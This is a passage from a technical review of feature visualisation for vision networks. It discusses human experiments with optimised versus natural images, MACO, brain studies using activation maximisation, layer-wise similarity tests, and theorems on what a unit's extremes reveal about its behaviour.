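The result for the blurred photographs is the most puzzling. Each left sharp only the patch that kept the activation highest when everything else was blurred. Marking the important region in nine different photographs nearly gives participants the answer, yet they did no better than with ordinary photographs. Perhaps they could see where the important region was but not what the nine regions had in common. The task may also be too coarse to show the benefit of better causal information. A square that covers 16% of a picture can hide an eye, a nose and much of the surrounding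 fur, so a person who knows that the unit responds only to eyes may have no advantage over one who thinks it responds to faces. The researchers acknowledge that the fixed size and shape of the squares limit the test's precision.

The experiment therefore counts against the claim that optimised images give people special insight into causes. It does not show that the images depict the wrong causes, because people may fail to use the information in them. The Brendel Group still gives feature visualisations "an important place within the field of interpretability" on its project page.

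### Guessing without an explanation

People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, so the photographs themselves must contain clues. The researchers tested four simple rules that need no explanation of the unit:

- keep the main object visible (63% correct)
- cover the area with less contrast, such as blue sky (63%)
- cover the area that people are less likely to look at, according to a model of human gaze (61%)
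- keep the centre of the picture visible (49%)

Three of the researchers judged which object was the main one. In 58 of the 180 trials their answers were too uncertain to use, often because the picture had no clear main object, and a random choice replaced them. The 63% is the average of their individual scores. When the Brendel Group combined the three judgements by majority vote, the rule was right 70% of the time, more often than the crowd workers were with any kind of reference. That comparison favours the rule, though, since a majority vote among the crowd workers would probably have raised their scores too.

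Optimised images also led people to less consistent answers. The researchers measured agreement between pairs of participants with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of trials in which two people give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The average was 0.33 among people who saw photographs, 0.28 among those who saw no references and only 0.14 among those who saw optimised images.

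Two people who are each right 67% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will agree in about 56% of trials, a kappa of 0.12. People who saw optimised images agreed at close to this level. People who saw photographs agreed much more often without being more accurate, so they must have shared many mistakes. Their answers also matched the gaze rule better than any other group's did. Photographs may have encouraged people to choose whatever stood out, while people may have interpreted the optimised images differently from one another. The researchers suggest that people use natural images more consistently because they are more familiar.

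### Easy units and hard ones

Accuracy varied much more between units than between kinds of reference image. Most units were close to the average or only just above chance. A few were much easier, including one in mixed5a, the eighth of the nine modules, that seems to respond to yellow and black together, which is easy to see in both its reference and query images. Participants scored clearly below chance on one unit in mixed3b, the second module, and neither its reference nor its query images show plainly what it responds to. This is the opposite of what we would expect if units always became harder to explain with depth.

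Different photographs for the same unit also gave very different scores. Only five crowd workers in each condition saw any particular set of query images, so some of this variation is noise. But people tended to do better when the two squares had more different effects, measured by

$$\frac{a_u(x_{m^+})-a_u(x_{m^-})}{a_u(x)}.$$

This ratio is small when a unit responds to something spread over the whole picture, such as a texture, because no single square can cover most of it. A low score for such a unit may be due to the limits of covering parts of a picture with squares rather than to a poor explanation.

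### Do better optimised images help?

The experiment tested only the standard 2017 method, so a better optimiser might have produced more useful images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* reports a version of the task using MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave in the image at a natural value. The 174 participants were in four groups, which saw either standard optimised images, MACO images, MACO images faded by the transparency map, or no reference images. Everyone judged 57 pairs of covered photographs for 19 class units, such as "peacock" and "broccoli", in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT).

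Fel and colleagues had to make the task harder than the original. In a pilot study with 42 people, those who saw no references were already right 83% of the time, because the square that had the smallest effect on the response often covered only background. For the main experiment, the researchers put that square on a different object or on another part of the same object. In the original task, people without references had managed only 60% on the Brendel Group's units, which were inside a network. Class units are much easier to guess because they usually respond to the object that anyone would name as the subject of the photograph.

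The researchers analysed the results as log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. The table shows how much each kind of reference image raised the log-odds compared with no reference images, and the corresponding change in the odds. The last column illustrates these effects by assuming that people without reference images were right 70% of the time.

| Reference images | Increase in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Accuracy if 70% without images |
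|---|---|---|---|
| Standard optimised images | 0.26 | 1.3 | 75% |
| MACO with transparency map | 0.69 | 2.0 | 82% |
| MACO without the map | 0.92 | 2.5 | 85% |

Both kinds of MACO image helped significantly more than the standard images. People did slightly better without the transparency map, though not significantly so.

Standard images did not differ significantly from no images, but their estimated benefit is positive. If its standard error is about 0.13, like those of the other comparisons, a small real benefit is quite likely. That would agree with the Brendel Group's experiment, in which standard images had a small but significant effect. Fel and colleagues' conclusion that standard images do not help people understand deeper networks is therefore too strong.

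The results also offer little support for the researchers' explanation of why the standard method fails. The researchers found excess fine detail for a vision transformer (ViT) but not for VGG. If this detail confuses people, MACO's advantage should be larger for ViT than for VGG16. But a statistical model with the same advantage for all three networks fitted the data about as well as one in which the advantage could vary. ViT was the hardest network overall, but this result includes the group who saw no images, so unclear pictures cannot be the whole reason.

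MACO's success here is good evidence that the choice of optimiser affects how much people learn. But no group saw photographs, and the experiment included no units from intermediate layers, so it doesn't show whether MACO images explain such units better than natural exemplars do. Class units are also a special case, because someone who recognises a peacock in the MACO image can choose the copy in which the peacock is less covered. They need to know which part of the peacock matters only when both squares fall on the bird.

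Later work has not filled this gap. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, used a prediction task much like the pointing task, but again compared networks rather than kinds of explanation. Predicting where a feature is active also differs from predicting what would happen if part of the image were missing.

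### Optimised images shown to brains

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they try to find out what a brain cell responds to. They choose the test pictures, and may leave out whatever the cell responds to most. In the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* (2026), Binxu Wang warns that it is tempting to call a cell that responds to a cat a "cat neuron". Optimised images offer a way around the limited choice of pictures. A brain provides a real test of these images, because a neuroscientist has to show them to a person or an animal and measure the response, whereas a computer can calculate an artificial unit's activation for any image.

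Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, did this with people. They used brain scans of people watching film clips to fit a model that predicts the response of each small block of brain tissue, called a voxel:

$$\hat r_v(x)=\sum_k w_{v,k}\,h_k(x).$$

Here the $h_k(x)$ are about 78,000 activations from many layers of Inception V3, a successor of InceptionV1. The weights $w_{v,k}$ come from the scans. A predicted brain response is a weighted combination of units, so activation maximisation works on it as it does on any other direction. The researchers ran 2,500 steps with random transformations and wave coordinates, much as in the 2017 method. The images showed eyes and mouths for voxels in face-selective regions, and streets and buildings for those in scene-selective regions.

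They then made images for five entire brain regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In both people, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images made for the other regions. The difference was significant for three regions in one person and one region in the other. Images based on four people's predicted responses also worked on four new people, with significant differences in three of the five regions.

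These results show that an optimised image can be sufficient for a strong response: when people see it, the response follows. They do not show that the same features produce the region's responses to ordinary scenes. The difference is easiest to see in an imaginary unit with the activation

$$a(x)=\max\big(w(x),\,3g(x)\big),$$

where $w$ measures wheels, $g$ measures a fine grid that never appears in photographs, and neither can exceed 1. The optimiser will produce the grid, which gives an activation of 3, while the best photograph gives 1. The grid really does cause the unit to respond. But wheels cause every response to a photograph, and someone who has seen only the grid has no way to predict that covering a wheel will remove the response.

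Brain recordings show a milder version of this problem. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, recorded from electrodes in the visual cortex of two monkeys and searched for images guided by the firing rate at one site. With no gradient to follow, they used an evolutionary algorithm. They showed the monkey a batch of images, measured the responses, and generated new images based on the ones that drew the strongest responses. Each search ran in parallel with two image generators: DeePSim, which mostly produces abstract textures, and BigGAN, which produces realistic pictures of objects.

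At one site in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, the search with DeePSim ended with an image of a brown curved surface, and the search with BigGAN ended with a bird-like creature on grass. The two images produced about the same firing rate, and both contain a curved edge, found in the bird's neck in the second image. This suggests that the site responds to a curved edge. The bird and the grass probably appeared because BigGAN was trained to draw whole objects. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image might have concluded that the site responds to birds.

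Wang and Ponce found some evidence that such pairs generally share local features. They estimated which parts of each image best predicted the response, and compared the maps for the two generators. The median correlation was 0.13 when both images came from the same site and almost zero when they came from different sites. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the overlap is small, so the shared feature will often be harder to identify than the curved edge.

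The choice of generator can also determine whether the search finds an image that raises the firing rate. In the primary visual cortex, the earliest area tested, all ten searches with DeePSim raised the rate significantly and none of the ten with BigGAN did. With BigGAN alone, these sites might have seemed to have no preferred image. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, however, the two generators succeeded about equally often, in 67 and 65 of 106 sessions.

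An explanation that predicts responses to natural images well can still fail when someone changes the images. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of a monkey's neurons, one based on an ordinary ResNet-50 and the other on a "robust" ResNet-50, trained to resist adversarial examples. The two models predicted responses to natural images almost equally well. The researchers then used each model to make images that should raise or lower the firing rate by set amounts, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The robust model's images changed the firing rate reliably and roughly as predicted, while the ordinary model's images controlled it much less well. The robust model had mainly strengthened the outlines of objects, such as face-like curves, while the ordinary model had mainly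 changed textures, such as fur.

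## Does a network process optimised images as it does natural ones?

An optimised image might raise a unit's activation through a pathway in the network that photographs never activate, as with the imaginary unit that responds to wheels but more strongly to a fine grid. One way to look for this problem in a real network is to compare how the layers below the unit respond to the two kinds of image.

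### Similarity layer by layer

*Don't trust your eyes* describes a comparison of how InceptionV1 processes optimised and natural images. Geirhos and his colleagues used class units, which are in the network's last layer, because it is clear what these should respond to. Photographs of cats share features such as paws, so they should activate some of the same units in earlier layers. If an optimised image for "cat" represents how the network recognises cats, it should activate those units too.

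For a given layer, the test works as follows:

1. Run two images through the network and list all of the layer's activations for each one.
2. Calculate the rank correlation between the two lists, which is high if the same activations are large for both images.
3. Average this correlation over pairs of photographs from the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), pairs from different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$), and pairs of an optimised image and a photograph of its class ($r_{\text{opt}}$).
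4. Rescale the last average so that it lies between the other two:

$$s=\frac{r_{\text{opt}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}.$$

The score is 1 if the optimised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else does. For example, if photographs of the class have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another, 0.10 to photographs of other things and 0.14 to the optimised image, the score is 0.2.

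The researchers counted 138 layers and sub-layers in InceptionV1, the largest of which produces 802,816 activations per image. They estimated that comparing all the photographs in the ImageNet validation set would take about 1,800 years. So they drew ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each with the standard 2017 method, and sampled from the possible pairs.

The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, which means that in these layers an optimised image for a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as a photograph of a different class would be. The score rose in the last third. Some rise there is almost unavoidable, because the optimiser maximises a class score that the network computes from its final activations. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

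To check whether any unfamiliar image would fail the test, the researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from NINCO, a dataset of things outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than optimised images were to photographs of their class. This rules out unfamiliar subjects as the explanation, but NINCO images are still photographs, with ordinary colours and contrast. Drawings or paintings would better test whether the strange style of optimised images explains the result.

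### How much the low scores mean

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images", which is a stronger claim than their result supports.

The upper benchmark includes things that an optimised image ought to leave out. Two photographs of aeroplanes often share a blue sky, which makes their activations more similar. If the sky has no effect on the aeroplane unit, an optimised image should not contain it, so its activations will be less similar to those of the photographs. An optimised image can therefore be good and still score somewhat below 1. A score near 0 in the middle layers is harder to explain this way, because wings should activate much the same units in both kinds of image.

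The test also compares activations position by position. A picture with cats' eyes in every corner would match a photograph of one cat poorly even if it activated the same channels. Averaging each channel over its positions before comparing would show how much this matters. Weighting each activation by its contribution to the class score would further improve the test, because background that contributes little to the score, such as sky, would then have little effect on the comparison.

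The low scores in the earliest layers probably matter least. The researchers accept that an optimised image may have different edges and colours from a photograph. In these layers, photographs of the same class may also be barely more alike than other photographs, which would make the score's denominator small and the score unstable. The researchers dropped the few layers where the two benchmarks differed by less than 0.01 and smoothed the curve across neighbouring layers.

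Most importantly, the test covered only class units, whereas most of the dispute over optimised images concerns channels inside the network. A class unit has every other layer below it, so there are more layers in which the two kinds of image could be processed differently than there are for any other unit. A channel in mixed3b has only a few layers below it, and these may process its optimised images in the same way as photographs. The test could be adapted to such a channel by replacing photographs of a class with the channel's natural exemplars.

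Passing the test would not make a picture trustworthy either. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass easily even if the unit responded only to the grass. A high score would also be weak evidence for methods that match the activations of real photographs, because those methods are designed to produce high scores.

### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the test on InceptionV1's class units and also found low scores for standard optimised images. But it reports much better results for a variant that starts from a photograph $x_0$ instead of noise and penalises changes to the activations $h$ in an early layer:

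$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\mathbb{E}_t\Big[a_u(t(x))-\lambda\,\big\|h(t(x))-h(t(x_0))\big\|\Big],$$

where $t$ is a random crop with added noise. The result looks like the original photograph with the target feature exaggerated.

The researchers made such images from 1,751 correctly classified photographs in 50 classes, penalising changes in mixed3a. With a moderate penalty, the images resembled other photographs of their class more than those photographs resembled one another. Without a penalty, their activations became more like those of standard optimised images. A very strong penalty kept them similar to natural images in early layers but made them less similar in later ones.

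Scores in early layers are high partly because the penalty keeps mixed3a close to its state for a real photograph. Later layers have no such constraint, so their scores are more informative. Gradient ascent evidently does not have to push a network into an unnatural state. The standard method's starting noise and its lack of constraint afterwards seem to cause much of the difference.

An optimised image can mislead viewers even when the network processes it much as it does natural images. When the researchers optimised a photograph of an iguana to raise its "school bus" score, the animal changed visibly, though "school bus" was among the classes that the original photograph suppressed most. A viewer might conclude that the network had seen something bus-like in the iguana. The researchers therefore recommend fading out the regions that did not contribute to the unit's response to the original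 photograph.

They also tested the images on people, using 50 units from mixed4e. Each trial used a photograph that activated the unit strongly but whose representation in the network differed from that of the unit's top exemplar. Participants then chose which of two new images activated the unit. They were right 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with the top exemplar and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports that accentuated images did significantly better (p = 0.021), but each figure has a standard error of about five points, so their lead over the top exemplar is doubtful.

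### What a unit detects and what it does

Even a picture that passes every test of this kind describes only a unit's input preference, meaning which images activate it. It leaves out the unit's downstream role, meaning what its activation changes in the rest of the network. The last channels of InceptionV1 make the distinction easy to see, because the network computes each class score directly from their averages:

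$$s_k=b_k+\sum_u w_{k,u}\,a_u.$$

If two of these channels responded to wheels in exactly the same way, their optimised images and natural exemplars would be identical, even if one had a large positive weight for "sports car" and the other a large negative weight for "speedboat". To learn that one channel raises the "sports car" score and the other lowers the "speedboat" score, a researcher has to look at the weights, or change the activations and see what happens to the output.

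Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, took the second approach. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation photograph. (The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label.) They then calculated how much of a channel's total effect came from the photographs that activated it most.

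| Photographs included | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block | Share of effect, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

A photograph among the top 100 contributes nearly eight times as much to a channel's effect as an average photograph. But there are so few of them that almost all of the effect comes from photographs that no one would choose as exemplars. An optimised image is usually made to produce an even higher activation, so it is even further from the cases that account for most of the channel's effect.

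The method may exaggerate this spread. If a channel is usually somewhat active, setting it to zero puts later layers in an unusual state even for photographs that have little to do with the channel. Replacing each activation with the channel's average would disturb the processing of those photographs less and might concentrate more of the effect at the top.

A unit's weaker activations can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. One channel in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Neither its top photographs nor an image that maximises its activation is likely to show these animals. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing such a channel with a weighted list of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations.

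Downstream roles may be more concentrated in other networks. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) measured how individual neurons in a vision transformer affect the final description of an image through later layers. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Its effect also pointed in roughly the same direction each time, so its role can be summarised in a few words. These effects through later layers differ from the total change in accuracy and loss, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

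The difference between what a unit prefers and what it does in the network is greatest for what Geirhos and colleagues call a silent unit, one that stays at zero for every image in the training set. Fixing its output at zero changes nothing on those images, so it has no role in processing them. An optimiser may still find a synthetic image that activates it. That image would correctly show what the unit responds to, even though the unit never activates in practice. Natural exemplars reveal the problem, because every photograph gives an activation of zero. It is therefore worth checking how strongly photographs activate a unit before interpreting its optimised image.

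### What the extremes reveal about a function

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter its optimised images while barely changing its behaviour on natural images. They then asked how much a unit's behaviour can vary while its optimised images stay the same.

Between 0 and 1, the functions $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=x^{20}$ both have their minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x=1$, so a perfect optimiser would return the same results for both. At $x=0.9$, however, $f$ gives 0.90 and $g$ gives 0.12. Someone who knows only the extremes cannot tell whether an input of 0.9 produces a strong response or a weak one.

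The theorems generalise this example. An image is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and a unit is a function $f$ that turns it into an activation, also between 0 and 1. Feature visualisation returns four things:

$$\Phi(f)=(x_{\min},\;x_{\max},\;f_{\min},\;f_{\max}),$$

which are the images with the lowest and highest activations, and those two activations. A decoder $D$ is any rule that turns these four things into a prediction of the activation for every possible image. A person who studies the pictures and then guesses is one kind of decoder.

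"Predict" can mean three things here, from strictest to weakest: giving the activation exactly, giving it to within a chosen error, or saying only whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

One decoder needs no insight at all. It always guesses the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, so it is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that, for many kinds of function, no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every $f$ there is another function $f'$ of the same kind, with the same optimised images, for which the decoder's largest error is at least

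$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The proof uses two functions that share their extremes but differ as much as possible in between. With the minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and the maximum of 1 at $x=1$, they are

$$f_1(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad f_2(x)=\min(2x,\,1).$$

The first function stays at 0 until halfway and then climbs, while the second climbs to 1 by halfway and stays there. At $x=0.5$, their values are 0 and 1. A decoder receives the same information about both functions, so it must make the same guess for both, and that guess is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. It must also place both values on the same side of the midpoint, so even the weakest kind of prediction fails.

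| What the user knows about the function | Exact value | Within a chosen error | Closer to maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network, trained or not | No | No | No |
| It is made of linear pieces, always rises or always falls, or is convex | No | No | No |
| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No | No |
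| It is linear with one input, or constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the theorem guarantees an error of a quarter of the range rather than half.

These results apply to a perfect optimiser, so better optimisation alone cannot overcome them. That would require either a method that provides different information, such as images at intermediate activations, or a user who knows more about the unit.

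### When the extremes are enough

The extremes determine any linear function of one input, because two points determine a straight line. A limit on how fast the function can change also helps. If the function runs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is never steeper than 1, it must be a straight line, but a limit of 2 is loose enough to allow both $f_1$ and $f_2$.

This may help explain why people learned more from optimised images of the robust ResNet-50 than from those of the ordinary one, since functions that change slowly tend to be more robust. But the experiment did not measure whether the robust network's units change slowly enough for any guarantee to apply.

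The negative result for linear functions with several inputs arises because the theorem lets each pixel vary freely between 0 and 1. The optimiser sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0, so the image reveals the signs of the weights but not their sizes. The optimised image of a first-layer filter reveals the whole filter only when the overall strength of the image is fixed.

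Take these two functions of two pixels:

$$0.9x_1-0.1x_2+0.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1x_1-0.9x_2+0.9.$$

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at $(0,1)$ and their maximum of 1 at $(1,0)$, but at $(1,1)$ they give 0.9 and 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a regulariser could make linear functions predictable again. So for a linear unit, the right regulariser makes the picture much more informative as well as legible.

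### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorems show that a misleading function always exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. This is also true of the result for trained networks, which covers any network that fits some set of data as well as possible. Its proof uses data chosen to suit the misleading function, and does not depend on photographs or on the labels in ImageNet.

The researchers accept this limitation. They argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to learn, but leave open how often this happens. Answering that question would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data.

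Experiments with people partly answer this question. Borowski and colleagues found that people who had seen optimised images chose the right photograph well above chance. Geirhos and colleagues reply that this doesn't contradict the theorems, because a person's way of interpreting the images may happen to suit one unit but would fail for some other function with the same images. The person can't know in advance which of the two they have.

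The reply is correct about guarantees, but it understates the evidence from the experiments. Most of the units tested were random samples from InceptionV1, so the high average accuracy is evidence that people's guesses tend to be right for typical units of that network. If training produced helpful and misleading units equally often, the average would have been close to 50%. A researcher can also check whether a particular unit is misleading by testing the prediction on photographs.

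The theorems are more relevant to the range between the extremes, where the functions in the proofs differ. With ResNet-50, optimised images barely helped people once the query photographs were slightly less extreme. The channel that responds to snow and then to dogs is another case where little can be inferred about weaker responses from the strongest one. The theorems did not predict either result, but they describe the same difficulty that occurs in these trained networks. The theorems also motivated the test of whether units with straighter optimisation paths are easier to explain.

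### Do photographs escape the theorems?

Natural exemplars pass the path-similarity test automatically because they are photographs, but the theorems still apply to them. Nine top and nine bottom photographs fix a function's value at 18 points, and without further assumptions it could take any value elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues accept that someone could build networks whose natural exemplars mislead.

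*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* describes another problem with selecting images by a cutoff. Most of the selected images will lie only just above it. If the number of photographs halves with every additional point of activation, for example, half of those above any cutoff will be within one point of it. The paper argues that a slight change in the cutoff can therefore replace many of the examples and suggest a different meaning. Its test used an artificial two-dimensional distribution, not photographs. The crowding also reflects how the unit responds to natural images, so it misleads only viewers who take the examples to be typical of the unit's strongest responses.

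Researchers can still use photographs to measure how well an explanation works without knowing anything about the function. The theorems require a prediction to hold for every possible image, nearly all of which look like noise, but a researcher usually needs it to hold only for most photographs of a certain kind. If an explanation gives the right prediction for 95% of 1,000 photographs drawn at random, its accuracy on further photographs from the same source is very likely within about 1.4 percentage points of that, whatever the shape of the function. Most random photographs barely activate a given unit, so always guessing "weak" would score well on such a sample. The test should therefore sample each part of the activation range separately.

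The same check works for an explanation that first came from an optimised image. This fits how Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, in a short summary of their work, advise using feature visualisation: to generate hypotheses rather than to confirm them.
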